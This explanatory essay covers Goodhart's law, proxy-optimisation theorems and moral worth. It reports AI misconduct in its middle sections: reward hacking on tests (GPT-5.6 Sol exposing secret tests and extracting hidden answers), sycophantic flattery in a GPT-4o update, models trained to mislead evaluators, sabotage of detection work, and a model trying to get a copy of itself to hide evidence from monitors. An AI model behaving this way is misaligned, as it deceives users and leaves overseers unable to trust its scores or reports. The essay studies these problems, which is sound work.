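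They therefore prove a second theorem with a stronger conclusion. For any level of value, however low, fully optimising an incomplete proxy ends at or below that level, provided that an omitted feature can fall far enough and a technical condition holds. The condition is roughly that no feature can keep changing forever, in either direction, without breaking the budget or lowering the total value.

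Neth has two objections to using this theorem as a general account of proxy failure. First, the theorem shows that optimisation would do great harm if an omitted feature could fall very low, but in a particular case the feature may not be able to fall that far. Second, the theorem's technical condition rules out any measure of value with a lower limit, and pushing on a proxy can surely do damage even if there is a limit to how bad things can get.

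His example has only two features. The true value is *x* + *y*, the proxy is *x* alone, neither can be below 0, and the limit on resources is

2^*x* + 2^*y* ≤ 20.

*x* could be the speed with which an employee handles claims, and *y* the care she takes over them. Her total is highest, at about 6.64, when both are about 3.32. If she cares only about speed, she will reduce *y* to 0. Then 2^*y* is 1, so 2^*x* can be 19, which makes both *x* and the total about 4.25.

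Whether this is a loss depends on where she began. If she started at (3, 3), the total has fallen from 6 to about 4.25. If she started at (2, 2), it has risen from 4 to about 4.25, and her employer is slightly better off for having rewarded speed. His loss is limited because *y* cannot fall below 0. If *y* could fall to −10, because a careless employee can do damage, the same proxy would lower the total to about −5.7 from either starting point.

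We can also follow the route from (3, 3).

| Speed (*x*) | Care (*y*) | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 3.00 | 3.00 | 6.00 |
| 3.58 | 3.00 | 6.58 |
| 4.00 | 2.00 | 6.00 |
| 4.25 | 0.00 | 4.25 |

At first she can work faster without taking less care, so the total rises. After that, the loss of care outweighs each gain in speed. At a speed of 4, the employer is still exactly as well off as when he started. Nearly all the damage comes with the last quarter-point of speed, which uses up the remaining 2 points of care. Someone who watched only her speed would see it rising more slowly and might think the bonus was losing its effect.

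Neth replaces the technical condition with two simpler ones. One of them, Minimal Balance, holds if every state with the highest possible true value has some omitted feature above its minimum. Fully optimising the proxy puts all the omitted features at their minimum, so it can never reach the best state when this condition holds. The condition holds in the example because the best state has *y* at 3.32.

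The employer learns from this modest result that he will miss the best possible outcome, which he may have had no way of reaching anyway. He is more likely to want to know whether he will end up worse off than he is now.

Under Neth's Actual Balance condition, fully optimising a proxy must leave things worse than doing nothing would have. The condition holds if some feature the proxy omits is currently above its minimum, and every feasible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than the present one. It holds at (3, 3), since no state without care has a total above 4.25, but fails at (2, 2).

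Neth finds Actual Balance plausible in many cases because the world is already "somewhat well-rounded". In his example, a university department counts publications. Its members may do better research for a while as they write more, and making each paper slightly less significant may even be worthwhile. But if significance fell to the minimum, no number of papers would make up for it.

The accountant's client is in the same position if unchecked accounts are worthless to him, but not if an hour of checking is worth no more than an hour of entering figures. So Actual Balance does not hold for every proxy. Whether it holds depends on how much the neglected conduct matters, how low it can fall, and how good things already are, since an institution that is doing well has more to lose.

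### Why improvement can turn into decline

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) gives a geometric explanation of how a proxy can work well at first and then fail. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions and adjusts its behaviour to earn more of a numerical reward. Karwowski and colleagues compared how a true reward and a proxy reward changed as the program pursued the proxy.

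Each way of behaving can be represented as a point that records how often the program takes each action in each situation. The points for all possible ways of behaving form a solid shape with flat faces in many dimensions. A reward is a direction in this space, and a program earns more of it by moving further in that direction. If the angle between the true reward and the proxy is less than 90 degrees, any step inside the shape in the proxy's direction also raises the true reward. Pursuing the proxy can lower the true reward only when the program reaches a face and has to move along it.

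A walker in a field has much the same problem. She wants to get as far north as possible, but her compass points 60 degrees east of north. In the open, each metre she walks in that direction takes her half a metre north. Then she comes to a fence that runs from north-west to south-east. If she follows it south-east, each metre still takes her about 26 centimetres in the direction of the needle, but it also takes her 71 centimetres south. If her compass had been only 30 degrees out, she would have followed the fence north-west instead and kept getting further north.

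This explains why proxies closer to the target fail less often. It also explains why stronger optimisation is more dangerous, because the program meets more faces, and each may turn it the wrong way. In conduct, the faces are limits such as the length of a working day. A nurse with time to spare can become both quicker and kinder, and she has to choose between the two only when she has no spare time left.

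Karwowski and colleagues tested how common the effect is in small artificial worlds, such as grids of up to 14 by 14 squares, with randomly generated rewards. The true reward dropped from its peak in 19.3 per cent of the experiments. In the rest, it was at its highest at the end, when the program had pursued the proxy as far as it could. The effect can therefore occur without a specially constructed example. But we can't infer from these experiments how often proxies fail in hospitals or schools, where nobody picks the target and the measure at random.

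They also derived a rule for when to stop. The program stops when its gain in proxy reward per unit of change in its behaviour falls below a threshold, which depends on the largest angle by which the proxy could be wrong. For the walker, the gain is 1 metre per metre in the open, and the threshold is the sine of the angle. If she knows her compass is at most 30 degrees out, the threshold is 0.5, so she stops at the fence, where her gain drops to 0.26.

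In fact, she could have got further north by going on. But as far as she knows, the direction she wants could lie 30 degrees to the other side of the needle, and then following the fence north-west would take her away from it. The rule protects her against the worst possibility consistent with what she knows, but she gives up some progress when the worst is not true. In the experiments, the rule always prevented the drop, but on average it lost between 10 and 44 per cent of the reward, depending on the size and type of the artificial world.

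The rule also needs a reliable upper limit on how wrong the proxy could be. If that limit is too low, the program may do as much damage as it would have done without the rule. A manager has no angle to put into the formula, but she could do something similar by asking how much her staff's behaviour is changing for each point gained on the measure. If they are reorganising their whole working day to raise a score from 97 to 98, it may be time to stop pushing for a higher score.

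### Can too much skill be the problem?

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, reach a more pessimistic conclusion about proxies based only on outcomes. Under their conditions, a sufficiently capable agent pursuing a fixed proxy of this kind does worse than an agent that acts without any knowledge of its surroundings or of what people want, unless the designer has supplied an impractically large amount of information about her values. A robot that moves its joints at random, for example, will fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless.

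A computer program that runs an electricity grid might earn its reward partly by keeping down the number of power cuts. If most cuts happen because sensors shut down part of the grid to protect it, the program could reduce the number of cuts by making the sensors less sensitive, which would increase the risk of a catastrophic blackout. The falling injury rate at Texas City similarly reassured BP's managers, but they had not set out to lower it by making an explosion more likely.

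The designer could forbid this trick once she had thought of it, but Marklund and colleagues argue that she would have to think of too many tricks. Their main theorem assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent, so the agent cannot learn anything about one outcome's value from another's. They extend the theorem to groups of similar outcomes with the same value, but the agent still cannot learn about one group from another. That assumption seems too strong for most conduct, since an employee who learns that forging a receipt is wrong can infer that forging an invoice is wrong too.

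Even in this model, moderate optimisation can help. Marklund and colleagues prove that, under a mild condition, some proxy combined with a limited amount of optimisation does better than acting in ignorance, however little information the proxy contains. This result, which they call "Goldilocks' Law", shows that a suitable amount exists, but not how a designer could recognise it.

### What the theorems leave open

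Neth's result concerns what happens as a proxy approaches its highest value, and he admits that it doesn't show how soon things get worse. That depends on the route to that value, which the model doesn't specify. A firm that pays a small bonus for speed may stop at a speed of 4, where the total in his example is still 6. But true value can also start falling straight away.

The theorems about omitted features assume that the proxy stays fixed. Institutions can change what they measure, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that regular changes can in principle prevent the damage, although whoever makes them must know a lot about what the proxy leaves out. The tail results also assume a fixed pattern of errors, but a bonus for clean records can change that pattern by tempting people to forge receipts. A firm can't use any of these theorems to predict how many people will start forging.

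Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, accept that the tail results hold only for particular families of distributions. But they argue that because we can't write down the true goal, we can't measure a proxy's errors, and so can't know in advance where pushing on the proxy will start to do harm. They conclude that harm is a plausible default for AI systems with very general goals, and that developers should limit how strongly they optimise such systems.

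The point about not knowing is sound, but it does not make harm likely, because if we cannot measure the errors, we cannot say that they are heavy-tailed either. The stronger part of the argument is that a proxy for a complex goal can go wrong unnoticed in many ways. This is a good reason for caution when mistakes would be hard to reverse, but a weaker one for a firm that can try a bonus for three months and then do a full audit.

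All the models also assume that there is a true target and that we can represent it as a number for each state of the world. Maier and colleagues doubt this even for one person, because experiments show that people's preferences are systematically inconsistent. Good conduct is also hard to represent this way because some of its requirements don't seem open to trade-offs. Many people think that a nurse must not falsify a patient's chart, however much time it saves. Neth replies that the true value function can be as complicated as we like and can include fairness or justice. But adding more to the function makes it harder to calculate with.

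Actual Balance requires less than the other results. To use it, an employer only has to judge whether an office that handled claims as fast as possible, with no care, would be worse than his current one. He doesn't need to put numbers on speed and care.

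## What happens when AI systems are trained towards scores and approval?

AI developers can optimise for a proxy much harder than an employer can. Their software can score thousands of attempts at a task and keep adjusting the model that made them, while an employer who rewards speed may wait months to see how staff respond. Developers can also record every step, so AI training has produced some of the clearest measurements of the effects of optimisation pressure.

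A language model is a program that writes text in reply to a prompt. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes one common way to train it. The model writes responses, the developer rates them, and training makes highly rated responses more likely and poorly rated ones less likely. The rating, called the reward, is a proxy for good behaviour. It can come from a reward model, a second program trained to predict which of two answers people will prefer, in which case the method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It can also come from an automatic check, such as a test suite that runs the model's code and checks whether the results are correct.

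A reward model gives each answer a score. In the usual formula, the chance that a person prefers an answer with score *a* to one with score *b* is 1/(1 + *e*^(*b* − *a*)). An answer that scores 1 point higher than another has a 73 per cent chance of being preferred, and one that scores 2 points higher has an 88 per cent chance. The formula does not account for whether an answer is true. If people tend to prefer confident answers, the reward model will learn to score confident answers higher. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey of the field, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) point out that a valid proof and a made-up argument can get the same score.

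### An experiment with a known truth

Testing whether training against a reward model goes wrong would require people to judge a huge number of answers. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used a large reward model and treated its scores as the truth. They used this "gold" model to compare 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models, the proxies, on the results. Finally, they optimised a language model against a proxy and measured how the gold score changed.

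The experiments used two methods to optimise for the proxy score. One was reinforcement learning. The other, best-of-*n*, leaves the language model unchanged, but has it write *n* answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. With both methods, the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell.

For best-of-*n*, a simple formula fitted the gold score:

gold score = *d* × (α − β*d*)

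Here *d* is the distance between the optimised answers and the model's original ones (the square root of the KL divergence), and α and β depend on the proxy. The gold score starts at 0, peaks at *d* = α/2β, and returns to 0 at twice that distance, where the whole gain has been lost. For reinforcement learning the formula is *d* × (α − β log *d*), so the score falls more slowly after its peak and reaches 0 at about 2.7 times the peak's distance.

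Gao and colleagues chose the first formula using values of *n* up to 1,000, then tested it successfully up to 60,000. This extended the range of *d* much less than the range of *n*, because *d* grows slowly with *n*. It is about 1.2 for the best of 10 answers, 2.4 for the best of 1,000 and 3.2 for the best of 60,000.

Gao and colleagues think the fall happened mainly because optimisation produced answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. For example, if longer answers tend to be better among ordinary answers, the proxy may score longer answers higher at any length, and optimisation then produces answers that are far too long. Independent, normally distributed noise in the proxy would not explain the fall, because it only shrinks the gains from harder selection.

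Larger proxies, and proxies trained on more comparisons, allowed higher gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies were hardly better than chance. A larger language model gained less from optimisation because it started from a higher score, but its gold score peaked at nearly the same distance from the original model. Developers often add a penalty for moving away from the original model. In this experiment, the penalty worked like stopping early. It did not raise the gold score at any given distance, though this result may depend on the settings.

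Gao and colleagues also calculated that if developers split training into *k* rounds, and collected fresh judgements to train a new proxy before each, the gold score should rise by β*d* log *k*. They didn't test this prediction. A firm would do the equivalent by repeatedly redoing its full audit and updating its measure.

The gold scorer is itself a program, so the experiment shows how a proxy drifts from the scorer it imitates but leaves out the mistakes of human judges, who sometimes choose answers that only look right. Gao and colleagues also thought their models were too weak to manipulate the scorer, and warned that their formulas might not hold for stronger ones.

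### How much more feedback helps

Researchers have since found the same rise and fall in training methods that have no separate reward model. They have also found that combining several reward models helps, as does marking down answers whose scores are uncertain. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) summarises this work and addresses how far one can safely optimise with a given amount of feedback, a question the 2022 experiment left open.

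They model the problem as choosing from many possible answers whose true quality follows a bell curve. A developer with 1,000 comparisons between pairs of answers has information about at most 2,000 answers and knows nothing about the rest, so on average she can't do better than pick the best of those 2,000. The best of many draws from a bell curve improves very slowly as the number of draws grows. On average, the best of 10 is 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 100 is 2.5, and the best of 1,000 is 3.2.

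Aouad and colleagues prove that the average gain in true quality can't exceed

σ × √(2 × the smaller of *K* and log(1 + 2*pM*)),

where σ is the standard deviation of quality, *K* is the KL divergence from the original model, *M* is the number of comparisons and *p* is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. If *p* = 1, the limit set by the data is 3.9 standard deviations for 1,000 comparisons and 5.4 for a million. A thousand times as much feedback therefore raises the ceiling by less than 40 per cent. Once *K* exceeds the logarithm, moving further from the original model can't raise the ceiling at all, and with a flawed proxy it risks making the answers worse.

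Researchers tested the effect of the data in an updated version of the 2022 experiment, using a much larger gold scorer and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they found the value of *n*, up to 8,192, that gave the highest gold score. These peaks rose roughly in line with the square root of log *M*. The pattern also held when they added noise that reversed about a third of the verdicts.

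The experiment is stronger evidence for steeply diminishing returns than for the exact formula, because log *M* without the square root fitted about as well for the smallest proxy. The judge was again a program, and Aouad and colleagues reweighted or selected existing answers without training a language model on the proxy. They list human preferences and real training among the things still to test.

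### More convincing without being more correct

Human judges, unlike the gold scorer in these experiments, get tired and run out of time. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) examined whether training for approval makes a model better at its task or only better at persuading the people who check its work.

Wen and colleagues used two tasks with known answers. In one, a model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. Evaluators had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other, a model wrote a program. Evaluators had ten minutes to decide whether the program was correct, and could run it and write their own tests. For the first task, the researchers trained one model with a reward model built for that task and another with a general reward model based on users' preferences between chatbots.

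After training, evaluators approved a larger share of outputs, with increases of 6.0 percentage points for the task-specific reward model, 9.4 for the general one and 14.3 for programming. Correctness hardly improved. The evaluators also made more mistakes, and in particular accepted more wrong answers.

| | Wrong outputs accepted, before training | After | All judgements that were mistaken, before training | After |
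|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 41.0% | 65.1% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Questions, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% | 31.3% | 45.7% |

In the first row, evaluators ended up doing worse than chance, even though they tried at least as hard as before. They used the full three minutes on the questions both before and after the training, and afterwards they spent slightly longer on the programs and wrote slightly more tests. But the trained model's arguments for wrong answers were more consistent, and its invented evidence was more believable. Its wrong programs were harder to read, so the evaluators relied more on their own tests, which those programs often passed.

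The programming reward would have looked like a good proxy before anyone optimised for it. In a pilot study, evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests in the official set. The correlation between this reward and a human evaluator's verdict was 0.59, close to the 0.63 between two human evaluators. After training, one of the model's programs passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 27 per cent of the official ones. The untrained model's attempt at the same problem passed 58 per cent of the official tests, but the evaluator rejected it.

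### A dispute about the experiment

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code for this experiment and found serious problems with the question-answering task. The software cut the passages so short during training that about 87 per cent of the examples no longer contained enough information to determine the answer. The reward models did not receive the passages. The model therefore couldn't learn to answer correctly, and the reward models couldn't reward it for doing so, so training could only make its arguments sound more convincing.

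They repeated the training with the general reward model, but gave it and the language model enough of the text, and also switched to a newer language model. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent, whereas it had hardly changed in the original experiment. When they cut the passages again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it didn't fall as the reward rose. They corrected only this set-up, one of three, and did not repeat the study with human evaluators.

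An earlier version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, includes a reply from the original team. The team says that many developers cut long texts to save computing power. It also says it withheld the passage from the task-specific reward model on purpose, because real people don't have time to check a long source. The critics object that the original paper never mentioned either feature and presented its training as standard practice.

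The corrected run is good evidence that training for approval does not necessarily make a model misleading when the scorer can check the facts. The original run is closer to the case of a manager who approves reports on subjects she knows nothing about. The programming result has held up better. In that experiment too, the software cut short about a third of the problem descriptions, and a limit on program length may have encouraged dense code, but the critics said they would be "somewhat surprised" if such flaws explained most of the effect. However, the result depends on only ten evaluators, and the increase in their error rates barely reached the usual threshold for statistical significance.

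Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for approval creates an incentive to mislead people, and say this has already happened in products people use.

### The flattering update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released one such product, an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. The updated model flattered people, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April the company could see that something was wrong, and on 28 April it began restoring the previous version.

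According to OpenAI, the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. These ratings are often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users sometimes favour answers that agree with them. The company believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, together weakened the main reward, which had limited flattery.

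A new reward can make training favour flattery even if it has little weight. Suppose a frank answer scores 8 on the main reward and 4 on users' approval, while a flattering one scores 7 and 9. On the main reward alone, the frank answer scores higher. If approval counts for a fifth of the total, the frank answer gets 7.2 and the flattering one 7.4, so training starts to favour the flattering one. The insurance company Kerr described had a similar problem when it judged its staff by complaints.

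OpenAI could have caught the problem before the release. Its standard tests gave good results, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some of its expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the tests measured flattery. The company released the update based on the figures, despite the testers' impressions. It now calls this the wrong decision and says it will block future releases over such concerns even when the figures look good.

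The company had used its users' approval both as a reward during training and as evidence that the training had worked. A flattering model will tend to do well on both. The company's account of its mistake doesn't make it look good, but it was published within a week and gives no figures for how much each change contributed.

### When the score comes from a test

Flattery doesn't raise a model's score on an automatic test, and a program that gives the wrong output fails. But a test usually checks only the result, not how the model got it. Wang and colleagues argue that this rewards lucky guesses and invented reasoning along with real solutions. A model that can use a computer may also be able to access the test itself. Getting a high score in a way that defeats the score's purpose is called reward hacking.

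METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, encountered this problem in June 2026 when it assessed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Two weeks later, the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) introduced Sol as OpenAI's new flagship model. METR gives models software tasks and estimates a "time horizon", the length of task a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR (2026) reports that it detected cheating by Sol more often than by any other public model it had tested in the same way. In one task, Sol hid code in its trial submissions that revealed the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that stated the expected answer.

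The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR counted these attempts.

| Treatment of attempts that involved cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure |

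To see why the numbers are so far apart, suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, solves three properly, cheats on four and fails three. Its success rate is 30 per cent if cheating counts as failure, 70 per cent if it counts as success, and 50 per cent if we leave out the four tasks it cheated on. We can't tell from any of these figures how many of those four it could have solved honestly. In Sol's case, leaving out the cheating attempts also left METR with no results for several of its most informative long tasks.

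METR doesn't consider any of the three numbers a robust measure of what Sol can do. It judged that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models, based on the general trend and other test results that OpenAI supplied. It also warns that the rate of cheating can depend on how the instructions are worded, so a high rate may partly reflect the test.

People who use AI systems for research face the same difficulty, because these systems often try many ideas and keep whatever raises a score. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (Akhbari, 2026) describes the evaluator as the part of such a system most exposed to gaming. True quality sometimes takes a long time to appear. For example, if an AI system's task is to design a better successor, the successor's quality depends partly on how well it can design the next one.

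### Can one bad habit lead to others?

Language models that learn to cheat in one way may become more likely to deceive in others, much as an employee who learns to forge receipts may go on to lie about other things. Wang and colleagues report growing evidence of this. They suggest that a model can learn to treat satisfying the evaluator and doing the task as separate goals, and then look for the easier one.

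Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published an experiment on this kind of training in November 2025. Its researchers gave a model information about how to cheat on programming tests, then trained it on exercises where those tricks earned a reward. Once the model had learned to use the tricks, it also began to misbehave in other ways. For instance, when the researchers asked it to work on software for detecting such tricks, it sometimes sabotaged the work.

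The researchers then changed the instructions to say that the shortcut was allowed. The model still learned to take it, but showed much less of the other misconduct. A plausible explanation is that a model trained on human writing has learned that people who break one rule tend to break others. Taking a permitted shortcut breaks no rule, so it is no longer a sign of bad character.

This was a laboratory experiment by a developer on its own model. The researchers supplied the tricks and chose exercises where they would work. The experiment shows that misconduct can spread from one kind of task to another, but not how often this happens in ordinary training. Telling a model that it may cheat also doesn't make its test scores more accurate.

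### When the signs disappear

When developers find less misconduct in their tests, the model may not be behaving better. Some models behave differently when they recognise that they are being tested. Training that penalises only the signs of misconduct that developers detect can also remove those signs without stopping the misconduct.

METR therefore found Sol's open misbehaviour somewhat reassuring, because it thought this showed that OpenAI would also notice more worrying tendencies, such as systematic attempts to gain power. OpenAI had not trained Sol to keep suspicious thoughts out of its written reasoning, and such training would have rewarded it for hiding them. METR said it might be more worried by a future model with far fewer visible faults, since that model might have learned to avoid detection. This concern had some basis, because Sol often reasoned about the test environment,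 and OpenAI had reported incidents in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour.

Open faults are limited evidence of good detection, because METR and OpenAI know only about the faults that somebody noticed. Those faults show that the monitoring catches some misconduct, but not what share of it. METR says outsiders would need deep access to a developer's internal systems to check whether a model is getting better behaved or just better at evading the monitoring.

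METR's independence was limited. It worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its report. METR says the review did not change the report's conclusions or tone, but acknowledges that OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusions about risk that relied on confidential information.

### Is "cheating" the right word?

METR counts an attempt as cheating if the model improves its result by exploiting a bug in the test environment or by using a strategy the task disallows. This definition is based on what the model did, so METR can apply it without deciding whether Sol understood the rule or wanted to break it.

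In ordinary speech, a cheat is someone who knows the rules and breaks them for gain. One could object that a model has no stake in the result and only repeats what earned a reward in training, so the fault lies with the developers who set the reward. The same objection could be made to the word "mislead" in the title of Wen and colleagues' paper. They call the effect unintended, meaning only that the developers didn't intend it.

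The objection to the word "cheating" is stronger in some cases than in others. If a model rewarded for passing two simple tests writes a program that passes only simple tests, it has broken no instruction, and the word seems unfair. The word fits better when the model uses a method the instructions rule out, and an attempt to hide the evidence looks even more like cheating by a person. But a model could also behave this way because training rewarded something similar, and an outside tester who sees only the behaviour may not be able to tell the difference.

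An answer copied from a hidden file is no evidence that the model can solve the problem, so someone who only wants to know whether the work is sound doesn't have to decide what to call the copying.

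## Does it matter why the agent behaved well?

An employer can pay an honest expense claim without asking why the employee was honest, but her reasons matter when the employer decides whether to praise her or trust her with the safe.

In his *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Immanuel Kant describes a shopkeeper who charges everyone the same price, including children who would not notice if he overcharged them. His customers could easily go elsewhere, so fair prices are good for business. Kant grants that the customers get honest service, but says we can't infer from this that the shopkeeper acted from duty (version in the student collection *Primary texts for Kantian ethics*).

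A shopkeeper who charges fair prices only to protect his trade does nothing wrong by charging them, but he may deserve no moral credit for it. His honesty also may not last, because his prices so far are weak evidence of what he would charge a tourist who will never come back.

Good conduct can be reliable without earning the agent much credit, and the reverse is also possible. If competition stays so fierce that cheating never pays, the shopkeeper will stay honest, but he will deserve no more credit for it. *Moral Worth* (Arpaly, 2002) describes a woman who gives to a charity because it happens to phone on a Sunday morning when her credit card is within reach of the bed. She gives for a moral reason, so she deserves a little credit, but the charity shouldn't rely on her to give again next year.

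### What the shopkeeper lacks

In another of Arpaly's examples, two people give the same amount to Oxfam, one out of compassion and the other because her accountant recommended it. The gifts do the same good but don't deserve the same praise, so they differ in moral worth. A utilitarian can accept this as easily as a Kantian. Mill wrote that the motive "has nothing to do with the morality of the action", but he thought it made a great difference to our opinion of the agent.

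Kant thought an act has moral worth only if the agent does it from duty. Velleman contrasts a shopkeeper who gives correct change to attract customers with one who would prefer to shortchange them but doesn't, solely because it is forbidden. For Kant, only the second shopkeeper's honesty has moral worth. Without the motive of duty, he argued, the link between motive and right action is "only very contingent and precarious" (quoted in Isserow 2019, *Moral Worth and Doing the Right Thing by Accident*). Self-interest sometimes leads people to do the right thing, but it often leads them to do wrong.

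Many philosophers think Kant's condition excludes too much. In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn helps his friend Jim escape from slavery. Huck believes, like everyone around him, that this amounts to stealing from Jim's owner, and he resolves to turn Jim in. When the chance comes he can't do it, and he concludes that he is a bad boy. He can't be acting from duty, because he thinks his duty is to turn Jim in.

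Arpaly thinks Huck may still deserve praise, depending on what stops him. If he is merely squeamish, he did the right thing by accident. But if he has come to see Jim as a person like himself after so much time together, he is responding to what makes it right to help Jim, even though he doesn't know that it is right. On Arpaly's account, an agent deserves praise for a right act if she does it for the reasons that make it right. Markovits defends much the same view in *Acting for the Right Reasons* (2010).

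This explains how the shopkeeper's honesty can be accidental even if the market makes it perfectly reliable. He is drawn to fair prices for reasons unrelated to what makes them fair. Arpaly compares him to someone who reads *Lolita* for the scandal and so happens to read a very good novel.

Arpaly also argues that wanting to do right is not enough to earn moral credit. She imagines an extremist, Ron, who believes that killing people is generally fine but that killing a fellow Jew is wrong. He would like to kill Tamara, who is Jewish, but refrains because he wants to do the right thing. Arpaly gives him no credit, because Tamara's ethnicity is not what makes killing her wrong. An employee who submitted honest claims because they believed an act is wrong only if it ends up on somebody's file would make a similar mistake.

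### Right by accident

Kantians reply that Arpaly's account also assigns moral worth to acts that are right only by accident. Sliwa (2016), in *Moral worth and moral knowledge*, argues that an act has moral worth only if the agent is concerned to do what is right and knows that the act is right. Zoë Johnson King also holds that the agent must act because the act is right.

Isserow reports Sliwa's example of Jean, who drives a friend to an important meeting to save her from great embarrassment. That is a good reason to help, and on Arpaly's account Jean deserves credit. But suppose the only way to save the friend had been to kill her ex-boyfriend. If Jean cared only about preventing the embarrassment, Sliwa says, it was just luck that helping her friend meant giving her a lift.

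Isserow points out that very few people have such undiscriminating desires. Someone who would help a friend set up a computer would not necessarily help her set off a nuclear bomb. So the objection must be that Jean's motive doesn't guarantee she would stop short of murder. But Ron's case shows that a bare desire to do right doesn't guarantee this either, which is one reason for Sliwa to require knowledge as well. Ron believes truly that he shouldn't kill Tamara, but he reached that belief only through a false view of morality, so it hardly counts as knowledge.

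The accounts give different verdicts on Huck and Ron, but they agree about someone who behaves well only to keep a clean record.

| What moral worth requires | Employee honest only for her record | Huck | Ron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wanting to do what is right | No credit | No credit | Credit |
| Responding to what makes the act right (Arpaly, Markovits) | No credit | Credit, if he sees Jim as a person | No credit |
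| Wanting to do right and knowing that the act is right (Sliwa) | No credit | No credit | No credit |

The employee may know that padding a claim is wrong, but she would submit the same honest claim even if she didn't care about that. Her reason is the effect on her personnel file, whereas the claim is right because it is true and the firm's money isn't hers to take.

Most real cases are less clear. In the die-roll experiments, people seemed to want both to be honest and to look honest. Suppose an employee has both motives, and either alone would have been enough. Fearnley (2022), in *Moral worth, right reasons and counterfactual motives*, argues that on a view like Arpaly's she gets credit too easily, because the right reason need only be among those that moved her. On Fearnley's account, she must also be someone who would do the right thing for the right reasons in a range of similar, fairly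 normal situations. She might pass this test if she would still claim honestly while the auditors were away.

Fearnley illustrates the difference with two colleagues who each give a £500 bonus to charity for good reasons. Kirke spends hours fighting the wish to keep the money, while Lola gives hers away at once. Suppose Kirke's concern for the charity has a strength of 50 and his wish to keep the money 49, while Lola's concern has a strength of 40 and she has no wish to keep hers. If credit depends only on the strength of the concern an act displays, Kirke deserves more. Fearnley finds that hard to accept, since a slightly more tempting bonus would have changed Kirke's decision but not Lola's.

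Other philosophers think the credit someone deserves for an act doesn't depend on what she would have done in other circumstances. Markovits's example is a dog-lover who risks her life to save a group of strangers. She would have saved her dog instead if it had also been in danger, but it seems ungenerous to withhold praise for that reason. On this view, to apply Fearnley's test is to confuse the worth of an act with the virtue of the person.

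Isserow thinks this creates a problem for everyone. If a worthy act must not be right by accident, it seems we have to ask what the agent would have done in other situations, which many of these philosophers wanted to avoid. She proposes a weaker condition, that the agent act competently from morally relevant concerns. The dog-lover could meet that condition when she saves the strangers, whatever she would have done if her dog had been there. We would still need to know that before relying on her in an emergency.

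### Honesty in situations that never arise

How an agent would act in other situations may affect what she gives other people, even if it doesn't affect the credit she deserves for a particular act. The philosopher Philip Pettit argues in *The Robust Demands of the Good* (2015) that people provide some goods only if they act well in the actual situation and would also act well in situations that never arise.

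Pettit (2018), in *Restating the claims*, calls what I get when you tell me the truth a thin benefit. I get something richer if you are honest with me, because you would also have told me the truth if lying had been to your advantage. Pettit describes love and respect in the same way. Someone who loves me cares for me now and would still do so if I lost my job, and someone who respects me doesn't interfere with my basic liberties and would hold back even if he disliked my choices.

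Pettit doesn't require honest people to tell the truth in every imaginable situation. He leaves out situations where something outweighs the reason to be honest, and those where the person has a good excuse or is too ill to act on her reasons. A cashier who would take £50 from the till to get an injured child to hospital can still be honest.

But some of the situations that do count are extremely unlikely, and it isn't obvious why anyone should care about them. Pettit answers that whether we should care depends on where the danger comes from. With natural dangers, such as a virus, we want to make harm less probable, as a vaccine does. When the danger comes from another person's choices, we also want protection against a change in what he wants, which is why we value the law's protection even among people who wish us well. If you tell me the truth only because it suits you, I depend on it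 continuing to suit you, even if it always does.

Hurley, in a review of *The Robust Demands of the Good*, explains how Pettit reconciles this with the ordinary judgement that the opportunist did the right thing. Pettit distinguishes acts from actions. An honest person and an opportunist who both tell me the truth perform the same act, and it is the right one. But an action, in his sense, includes the disposition behind the act, so their actions differ, and only the honest person's is good.

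### Two employees and a camera

Suppose Ellen and Frank have handled cash for ten years under cameras that have never failed, and neither has taken a penny. If the cameras failed, Ellen would still take nothing and Frank would steal £5,000. Their records are identical and will stay that way as long as the cameras work.

A firm might judge Frank's disposition by its expected cost. If the cameras have a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing in a given year, that cost averages £5 a year, and it would be silly to pay Ellen £500 more to avoid it. On Pettit's view, though, Ellen gives her employer something that Frank doesn't, and the £5 doesn't measure it. This is convincing when applied to a friend or a business partner, who would be upset to learn the truth about Frank even if the cameras could never fail. It is less convincing when applied to a large company, which may care only about money.

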